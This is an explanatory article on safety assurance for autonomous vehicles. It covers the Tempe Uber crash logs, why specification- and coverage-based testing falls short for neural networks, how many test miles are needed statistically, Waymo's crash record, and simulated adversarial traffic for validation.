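# Assuring autonomous vehicles that learn, replan and act in groups

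## What changes in an autonomous vehicle, and why specifications and tests fall short

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft or other craft in which software steers, brakes and makes the decisions that a human driver or pilot otherwise would. Assurance means giving regulators, makers and the public good grounds for believing that such a vehicle is acceptably safe. Engineers have a settled routine for assuring conventional vehicle software. They specify what the system must do, build it, test it against the specification, and submit one fixed version for approval. This routine doesn't suit autonomous vehicles well. They recognise their surroundings with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Developers retrain those networks and install the results as updates. Planning software chooses a new course several times a second, and the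 right course depends on what everyone else on the road is doing.

After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, investigators published the car's record of what its software computed in the six seconds before impact. The record shows how these parts work in practice.

### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m., a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph. It struck and killed a woman who had walked out from the median pushing a bicycle, well away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the vehicle's logs.

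The software in an autonomous car does four jobs in turn. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to identify nearby objects. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

Uber's prediction step used the typical goal for an object's class and the object's past positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was expected to continue along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the perception step changed an object's label, the prediction step discarded the object's past positions and started again.

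| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
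| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | new plan: steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | plan no longer possible; software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert sounds; gradual slowdown begins |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time it relabelled her, it erased the record of the sideways movement that would have shown where she was going. The label "bicycle" held for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, but Uber had set the goal for bicycles as travel along the road, not across it.

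Uber had also limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up by no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed. By this rough arithmetic, which ignores processing delay, a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would still have left room to stop, but 1.2 seconds was too late. The software then withheld braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was meant to take over during that second, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

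The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, so Tempe was not purely a software accident. It is useful here because the vehicle logged no sensor or system fault and withheld the brakes as its designers intended. It was also inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. That domain covered a mapped route at speeds up to 45 mph, day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow.

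Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, and the braking logic in Tempe would have passed it. Validation means showing that a system that meets those requirements is also safe and fit for its real use.

### Retraining, in-service learning and replanning

The software in the car did not change during that drive, but between 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact it went from planning a swerve to having no plan. This is replanning, in which the same program produces a different output because the situation has changed. Every self-driving car does it continually. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, put the decision cycle for safe driving at around a tenth of a second.

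Engineers retrain a network away from the vehicle, usually on more data, and install the result as an update. Between updates, the vehicle runs a frozen model, whose parameters do not change in use. In-service learning would let the parameters change while the vehicle drives.

Official documents differ on whether road vehicles already learn in service. The International Transport Forum (ITF), in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), warned that after certification a vehicle's code base "may substantially re-write itself later" and so invalidate the certificate. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum on vehicle rules, has worked from a different assumption. Its *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that no update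 significantly modify a certified function without renewed certification. At a session recorded with UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' international body, OICA, supported the position that a new version of AI software relevant to approval needs its own approval. Minutes from 2021, in the GlobalAutoRegs archive, list continuous learning inside an individual vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, among the issues regulators had still to address.

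This evidence does not rule out cars that adjust their parameters on the road. But the UN documents are based on the working assumption that the model is frozen between controlled updates, and the ITF's warning seems to describe what the technology permits more than what manufacturers now sell. For today's road vehicles, the current problems are retraining and replanning.

### The conventional method

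The routine engineers inherited is easiest to follow on a simple function. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The numbers below come from that paper.

1. Engineers list the hazardous events, here an unintended departure from the lane, and grade each by risk.
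2. They turn each hazard into a safety goal and then a written requirement: the car's outline stays within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
3. They design the system and divide the requirement among its parts. Camera perception, for example, may misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for no more than 143 consecutive frames.
4. Programmers write code for each part, and trace every piece of it back through a requirement to a hazard.
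5. Testers work upwards, from single units of code to the assembled software to the vehicle, and check each level against the requirements for that level.
6. An authority, or in some countries the manufacturer itself, certifies that version.

This is called the "V model" because it is drawn with requirements descending on the left and tests climbing on the right. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, is built around it. That standard covers harm from malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has failed but a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. Most of what went wrong in the Tempe software falls under ISO 21448.

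The software part of ISO 26262 only partly applies when a component is a neural network. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 development techniques in that part of the standard, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to machine learning at all. Others carry over unchanged, mostly tests that treat the component as a closed box, such as trying values at the edges of the input range. Some need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues read the code line by line, which makes little sense when the "code" is a table of weights.

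The 40% figure counts the techniques that do not carry over, but it does not measure how much safety is lost. A few of those techniques matter little, such as a rule against using the same variable name twice. The count also assumes that learned components sit inside a conventionally programmed architecture. The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, and it is more worrying that most of the strongly recommended techniques that did carry over belong to the lower grades.

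The unit-level techniques cannot be applied to an end-to-end system, where one learned model goes from sensor data to driving decisions, because it has no separate units. Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should not encourage such designs. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software requirements one by one for components trained on labelled examples. Standards bodies have since added ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically on AI in road vehicles. Its scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, includes "output insufficiencies" of AI elements as well as hardware and systematic errors. Practice has moved more slowly, and according to a March 2025 proposal before UNECE, approval authorities still lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such functions.

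### Where the method breaks

The requirement "identify pedestrians" is easy to write and can be traced to a hazard, but refining it requires a definition of a pedestrian, and nobody has one that a programmer could use. Defining a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs leaves out wheelchair users, and perhaps the woman in Tempe, whose outline merged with a bicycle's. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suggested that such categories may be impossible to specify completely, since people themselves learn them partly from examples. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, also argues that for a program that receives an image as pixel values, "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon that no pixel contains. Developers use a set of labelled images in place of the definition.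 Because a finite set cannot cover everything a vehicle may meet on the street, step 4 of the routine has no complete specification to trace back to.

Partial specification is still possible. Salay and colleagues proposed a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall, which would at least rule out some false detections. Shahbeigi and colleagues went further and derived numerical targets for their lane detector, including classification accuracy of at least 0.889 and precision above 0.995, meaning that very few of the markings it reports are false. An accuracy of 0.889 allows an error in one frame out of nine, but the hazard is a long unbroken run of errors. If errors occurred independently in each frame, a run of 143 would essentially never happen.

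Errors are not independent, because a worn marking or a low sun spoils one frame after another. The case study accounts for this with an assumed growth factor, which raises the required accuracy to 0.973, then lowers the requirement to 0.889 after considering other safeguards in the design. It gives no probability for the worst case, an input that reliably fools the model, and instead requires developers to find and remove such inputs. The traceable number is progress, but it depends on a separate judgement about how errors are correlated.

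According to the NTSB, the design of the vehicle in the Tempe crash did not include consideration for people who cross outside a crosswalk. That requirement would have been easy to write down. Learned components make complete specification impossible in places, and they may also make developers more likely to forget the requirements they can specify.

#### Small changes in the input

A tester who has tried a conventional braking formula at 40 and 50 mph can infer something about 45 mph by reading the formula. But a passed test on one scene is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle a scene that looks almost the same. The classifier computes a score for each label and reports the highest. If "vehicle" scores 0.51 and "other" 0.49, a slight change in the lidar returns can reverse their order and abruptly change the output. In Tempe, the label alternated several times in 1.1 seconds, during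 which the woman can have taken only a couple of steps. Uber's prediction rule amplified the effect, because every change of label erased the object's history and moved its predicted path.

#### What coverage measures miss

Testers of ordinary software judge how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. For example, a programmer might write a rule that the vehicle brakes if the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed is under two seconds, and otherwise carries on. A test with a gap of 100 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second gives 10 seconds, so it runs only the "carry on" line. The coverage tool flags the braking line as untested, and the tester adds a case that runs it.

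Now replace the rule with a network of one neuron, which takes the gap *d* and the closing speed *v* and computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w v - d)$$

The car brakes when *h* is above zero. If training sets the weight *w* to 2, the network reproduces the two-second rule. If it sets *w* to 0.5, the car waits until half a second before collision. In the same test, the neuron computes max(0, 20 − 100) with *w* = 2 and max(0, 5 − 100) with *w* = 0.5. Both results are zero, so neither network brakes, which is correct. The test runs every line of code in both networks, so the tester sees 100% coverage and no sign that the second network is lethal.

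A few inputs can also run all the code of a full-size neural network. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code for every network tested, including three for driving. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, reports that one input is enough, because the decision logic is in the learned weights rather than the lines of code.

*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The same ten inputs activated only 2.5 to 3.9% of the neurons in the driving networks, so neuron coverage does at least show that most of the network has not been exercised. But if the single neuron is tested with a gap of one metre, it fires under both weights and both networks brake, so neuron coverage is 100% even though the fault is still there. Full coverage can be nearly as easy to reach in real networks. In *Towards Improved Testing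 For Deep Learning* (2019), two inputs activated every neuron of a small network for reading handwritten digits.

A more serious problem is that coverage may not find faults at all. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs that a network misclassifies, though they did find one for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause errors. Researchers continue to propose finer measures, by layer or by strength of activation, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) compares some of them. None is yet as widely accepted as branch coverage is for ordinary code.

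#### Counting what a planner might face

Suppose a planner makes only one decision a second, far fewer than a real one, and has five options: hold speed, speed up, slow down, move left or move right. Ten seconds of driving then allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences of decisions. If three other road users nearby each have the same five options, there are 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, joint sequences. A simulator that ran a million of these ten-second scenes every second would take about 290 trillion years to run them all.

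Most possible scenes are absurd, and many others differ in ways that cannot matter, so testers group similar scenes and try a few from each group. This works as long as the tester knows which differences are harmless. If the planner is programmed and perception is perfect, the tester can often tell. But when a learned classifier feeds the planner, a difference that seems harmless may change the label the classifier assigns, as happened 1.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe.

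The planner is therefore sometimes the easier half of the problem. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises a 2024 expert seminar. Participants reported successful experiments in applying formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of the software has a stated property) to decision-making and path-planning components, but doubted that anyone could do the same for neural networks with very large inputs. Sifakis and Harel are more pessimistic about the system as a whole. They argue that once many vehicles interact, in numbers that keep changing, simulation and testing are the only realistic ways to judge the overall result, and that testers still lack rigorous criteria for when they have done enough.

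#### Evidence that expires

Uber's fleet had driven that route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The car that crashed was running software version 2018.071.3pl, which appears to be a date code for the 71st day of 2018. If so, the release was six days old at the time of the crash, and nearly all of those trips were evidence about earlier versions of the software.

With hand-written code, engineers can examine what changed between versions and retest what the change affects. They can do much less of this after retraining. Salay and colleagues point out that training a large network is a search with many possible end points, so even the same data can produce a network with quite different internals, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. The overall score can hide the difference. If an old version fails 100 scenes out of 10,000 and a new one fails 80, the new one is better on average,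 but all 80 of its failures may be in scenes that the old one handled.

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have correctly identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A replay of the crash is good evidence about that one scene, but the change also alters the predicted path of every other object the software relabels, and the replay doesn't test those predictions.

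Engineers need a way to record which evidence supports each claim, so that they can see what an update has undermined. They usually use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are traditionally slow to review and largely manual. Participants in the 2024 seminar wanted them to keep pace with the quick release cycles of autonomous systems, and found that the industry had not agreed on how to structure them.

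### Human drivers have no specification either

An obvious objection is to ask why a machine should have to meet a higher standard than a human driver. A teenager can get a licence by passing a short examination, although no one has ever written a complete specification of a human driver or measured what share of a driver's neurons the driving test activates.

Henry Liu has proposed a driver's test for autonomous vehicles. He told Fortune (2024) that it would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. According to S&P Global's summary, the UN rules of June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver.

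The reply is right that a complete specification cannot be a precondition for letting anything drive, because human drivers would not meet it either. It is also reasonable to judge any driver, human or software, largely by results. Anyone who demands proof that software will behave perfectly should also explain why the present arrangement is acceptable, given that the human in Tempe who was supposed to be paying attention was watching television.

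A driving test would not necessarily do for a machine what it does for a person. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), the safety engineer Philip Koopman observed that the human test has an important part that people do not think of as a test, the birth certificate. The examiner checks parking and signalling, but relies on the candidate being a sixteen-year-old human for everything else, such as growing cautious when a situation stops making sense or finding something reasonable to do when a tyre bursts, because people mostly have these abilities. No one knows how to check a machine for the same maturity, and Koopman notes that machine learning is notoriously bad at recognising when it is in an unfamiliar situation. The Tempe software produced contradictory labels for six seconds, a clear sign of confusion, but did not change its plan because of them until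 the last second and a half.

A human driver's faults are confined to that driver, but every 2017 Volvo in Uber's test fleet was running the same system as the car that crashed, so a fault in one was a fault in all of them. An update can also, in effect, replace every driver in a fleet overnight. The claim that a system is "as good as a competent human" is statistical, and fatal crashes are so rare per mile that the amount of driving needed to test it is itself a problem.

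## How much driving would prove safety, and what an update does to the evidence

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A test fleet that covers ten million miles without a death has therefore shown very little about its safety, because human drivers would also cover that distance without a death about nine times in ten. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles would be enough to demonstrate safety.

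### The RAND calculation

Let *R* be a vehicle's true rate of deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

$$(1-R)^n \approx e^{-Rn}$$

A clean record becomes convincing once a vehicle as dangerous as a human driver would have been unlikely to achieve it. For a confidence level *C*, that means driving until this chance has fallen to 1 − *C*, which gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{R}$$

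At 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, and dividing it by the human fatality rate gives an *n* of about 275 million miles. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have none only 5% of the time. A fleet of 100 test vehicles running day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Driving 275 million miles without a death is the test that needs the fewest miles, but most good vehicles would fail it. A car 20% safer than a human driver would still average 2.4 deaths over that distance, with only a 9% chance of having none. To show an improvement of that size, a tester has to accept that deaths will happen and compare the car's total with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this takes 11 billion miles, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.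 Human drivers would average 124 deaths over that distance and the safer car 99. Chance alone moves a count near 100 by about 10 in either direction, so the test needs this many miles to make a gap of 25 stand out. The hundred-car fleet would need 518 years to drive that far. Detecting a 5% improvement would take it 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years.

Even these figures are somewhat low, because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

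The RAND report's assumption of a hundred-car fleet is out of date. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page. That is within 2% of the RAND figure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total six months earlier as 170.7 million, so Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year. At that rate, it would still need more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles.

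### Dividing the miles among releases

Putting Waymo's total straight into the formula would be a mistake, because the formula assumes that every mile carries the same small risk and that what happens on one mile doesn't affect any other. For this to hold, the vehicle, roads and weather must stay the same, and crashes must not come in clusters.

Real fleets break all of these assumptions. Waymo keeps adding cities, and since none of its established ones gets much snow, its miles there provide no evidence about driving in snow. Failures are also likely to cluster, because every car runs the same software and one flooded district could cause dozens of them to fail in an afternoon. Statisticians have some ways to handle clustering, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the independence assumption altogether.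 Software updates weaken the argument more, because they change the system being tested.

If a fleet drives 275 million miles in 60 weeks without a death and receives new software every six weeks, it drives 27.5 million miles on each of its ten releases.

| Evidence counted | Miles without a death | Highest fatality rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten releases, treated as one system | 275 million | the human rate |
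| Newest release, after six weeks | 27.5 million | 10 times the human rate |
| Newest release, after one week | 4.6 million | 60 times the human rate |

To get the first row's result for a single release, the company would have to freeze its software for 60 weeks and leave every known fault unfixed.

The pooled record supports a claim about the average of the ten releases, but not about each one. Suppose nine of them were perfect and the tenth was five times as dangerous as a human driver. The tenth would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over its six weeks, but there is a 22% chance that it would cause none and the pooled record would show no deaths.

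### Carrying old evidence forward

Developers intend most updates as improvements, and most of them probably are, so discarding all the earlier miles wastes information. The proposed methods for using those miles rely on Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts from a stated degree of belief, called the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. But a few miles without a death hardly change the prior, so the conclusion depends mostly on what the assessor assumed. Assessors often choose the prior's shape for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions that nobody has defended.

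In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the vehicle.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through a case in which the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The worst prior consistent with this puts the other 10% on a vehicle only marginally more dangerous than a human. To be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, starting from 9 to 1:

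$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{e^{-1.09\times10^{-10}\,n}}{e^{-1.09\times10^{-8}\,n}} = 19$$

The required distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. The very safe vehicle has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, and the one slightly worse than a human driver has a 47% chance, so a record without deaths roughly doubles the odds that the vehicle is the very safe one. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10%, the same formula gives 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

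In the favourable case, the driving raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and the 90% has to come from other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that stop the car without relying on machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. Simulation and the track record of systems that passed similar checks can add to the confidence. Even so, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a lot to ask for a road vehicle, because the human fatality rate includes every death, even those in which somebody else drove into the car.

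The result is also sensitive to a single death, which raises the requirement in the same formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The cautious prior must include the possibility that the safe vehicle is almost perfect. Such a vehicle would hardly ever be in a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence against that possibility. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers conceded that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

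#### What a belief in improvement is worth

Engineers have long used the failure history of old mechanical parts to assess new ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended this practice to software. They used a conservative Bayesian method to assess a replacement that assessors think is better than the original. Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to vehicles. Their assessor keeps the earlier belief about the old version and adds a degree of confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The table gives the further death-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

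| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The old evidence keeps its full value only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than its predecessor. At 99% confidence, using the old record saves about 50 million miles compared with assessing the new version from scratch under the original 90% belief. At 80%, the old record appears to be worse than useless, because using it takes 170 million miles and starting from scratch takes 69 million. This happens because the two routes start from different beliefs. An assessor starting from scratch is 90% confident that the new version is 100 times safer than a human, while one using the old record believes only that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the two results,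 and advise against discarding knowledge just because it gives an unwelcome answer.

A very long clean record for the old version can increase the amount of driving needed to show that the new one is safe, because a longer record fits better with the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it less safe.

In the imagined fleet, an assessor with 99% confidence in each update would wait about four weeks for the fleet to drive the 19 million miles. That is two-thirds of the way through the release's life, so the public would by then have taken most of the risk. Doubt also accumulates across updates. If each of ten updates is 99% likely to be harmless, confidence that the last is no worse than the first is only about 90%. Even 99% confidence in a single update is hard to justify for a retrained network, because its average score can improve while it fails in new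 ways. Support for that confidence would have to come from testing before release, for instance in simulated traffic built to provoke failures.

Even if an update is certain to be an improvement, reusing the old version's prior can make an assessor overconfident. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old version is harmless and a 10% chance that it kills ten people per 100 million miles, and that the update is certain to cut that rate to two. The new version then drives 50 million miles without a death. An assessor who reuses the old prior will be 99.9% confident that the new version is harmless. The correct figure is 96%, because a version that kills two people per 100 million miles is more likely to drive that far without a death than one that kills ten. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that an assumption that is cautious for one purpose can produce unjustified optimism when used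 for another.

Another approach is to follow the trend across updates. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human took over from the software. In the 2020 paper, they recommend using forecasts from such models to plan tests but argue against basing safety decisions on them.

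### Counting crashes instead of deaths

A few days after the RAND report became news, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are far more common. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from becoming fatal, so a car that crashes less should also kill fewer people. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

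RAND's own table supports the arithmetic:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events observed | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is unrealistic for crashes, since no fleet drives millions of miles in city traffic without a minor crash. But a large fleet can now drive the miles in the bottom row, and bigger differences take far fewer miles to detect. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rate of low-severity events.

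The weak point is the assumption that minor crashes and deaths rise and fall together. A fault like the one in the Tempe car might cause no minor crashes and still kill people. A fleet could also have many minor crashes without being dangerous, since 41% of the collisions that Waymo has had to report changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counting crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag is a reasonable compromise, because these crashes are serious but still common enough to count.

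### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's data page compares its driverless miles through June 2026 with a human benchmark. The benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes, raises it to account for the 32% not reported to police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
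|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A standard 95% interval for a count of three gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The reduction also varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 compared with 169, though a car can't do much about being hit from behind.

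These figures are self-reported, but they use the methods of a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that this paper also found the largest reduction at intersections.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, reviews the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government and counts only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval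 from 60% to 75%. Some crash types were too rare to judge. For example, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only three crashes.

Waymo crashes less than human drivers in both analyses, but the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute's figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, while the institute's figures imply about 76% fewer. Part of the injury reduction also comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes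 in the institute's analysis had nobody on board.

The driving record so far provides almost no evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but at the human rate Waymo's cars would have been in only about one, with a one-in-three chance of being in none. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it does not publish that category separately.

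#### What the total shows about the current release

All these figures pool many software releases. Waymo says, correctly, that dividing the miles reduces statistical power, and adds that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. It also treats the totals as a check on its process for approving releases, which is the best argument for pooling. If a company's crash rate has stayed low over many releases, its way of deciding what to release probably works. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point when they note that their 68% reduction is in line with the 64% and 55% found in earlier studies.

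A process that usually works can still let through a bad release, which would change a large cumulative total only slowly. The imagined fleet drives 4.6 million miles a week, a little above Waymo's average for the first half of 2026. Based on Waymo's injury figures, that fleet would have about 17 injury crashes a week with a release as bad as the human benchmark and 3 with a typical Waymo release. If Waymo published its crashes and mileage by release, outsiders could tell within a week or two whether a new version had fallen back to the human level.

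Smaller declines in safety are harder to detect. Over its full six weeks, a typical release would have about 18 injury crashes, and one that was 50% worse would have about 28. An alarm set to go off falsely for no more than one release in twenty would catch the worse release only a little more than half the time. The closest thing to a public breakdown is the institute's table by year, which shows Waymo's rate falling from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Those rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, so the difference could be chance.

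Injury counts also miss dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses, which led Waymo to recall its software.

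## Simulated traffic trained to find failures

Developers need to find faults in a release before it reaches the road, and simulation lets them do so without hurting anyone. But realistic simulated traffic is nearly as uneventful as real traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated an autonomous vehicle on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in every six million runs of 400 metres. Measuring a rate that low to within 30%, with 90% confidence, requires about 30 crashes, which takes 190 million runs.

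The researchers trained the surrounding cars to drive dangerously at well-chosen moments, then corrected the results for the added danger. They reached the same precision with an average of 91,000 runs.

### Importance sampling

The correction is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. Suppose one in every 10,000 cars overtaking an autonomous car cuts in sharply. The autonomous car crashes in one in 100 of these cut-ins and never crashes otherwise, so its natural crash rate is one per million overtakings. A tester would have to simulate 50 million overtakings to see 50 crashes.

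Now the tester changes the traffic so that half of the overtaking cars cut in sharply. Only 10,000 overtakings then produce 5,000 cut-ins and about 50 crashes. The raw crash rate is far too high, but the tester knows by how much, because sharp cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as they should be. Each crash therefore counts as one five-thousandth of a crash:

$$\frac{50 \times \dfrac{0.0001}{0.5}}{10{,}000} = \frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = \text{one in a million}$$

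This recovers the natural rate with a small fraction of the runs.

In a longer scene, the surrounding cars choose a manoeuvre every tenth of a second. The weight of a whole run is then a product over all its steps:

$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here *s* is the position and speed of every car at step *k*, and *u* is what the surrounding cars do next. *P* is the probability of that choice in natural traffic, and *q* is its probability in the test traffic. If the two kinds of traffic differ at hundreds of steps, the weights vary so much that one or two crashes can dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore kept almost all behaviour natural. At any moment, only the car that poses the greatest threat may make a hostile move, and a neural network sets the probability that it does.

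The weights still vary a good deal. The vehicle crashed about once in 310 runs in the trained traffic, so 91,000 runs contain roughly 290 crashes. About 30 crashes would have been enough if they had all carried the same weight.

### Leaving out the uninformative moments

Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Their reward favours traffic that makes the crash estimate less variable, but it gives a signal only when a run ends in a crash, and most runs don't. Even when a run does, most of its steps had nothing to do with the crash. Ordinary training still adjusts the network for every step, which adds noise that hides the few useful signals.

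Dense reinforcement learning, the paper's new method, skips uncritical moments in training and joins up the rest as though they followed one another directly. A moment is uncritical if nothing the surrounding cars could do would change the expected outcome. The researchers approximated this by estimating the risk of a crash within about the next second. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the autonomous vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes and collided with the autonomous vehicle. Training drops the 28 steps in between, so the reward for the crash passes straight back to the first cut-in.

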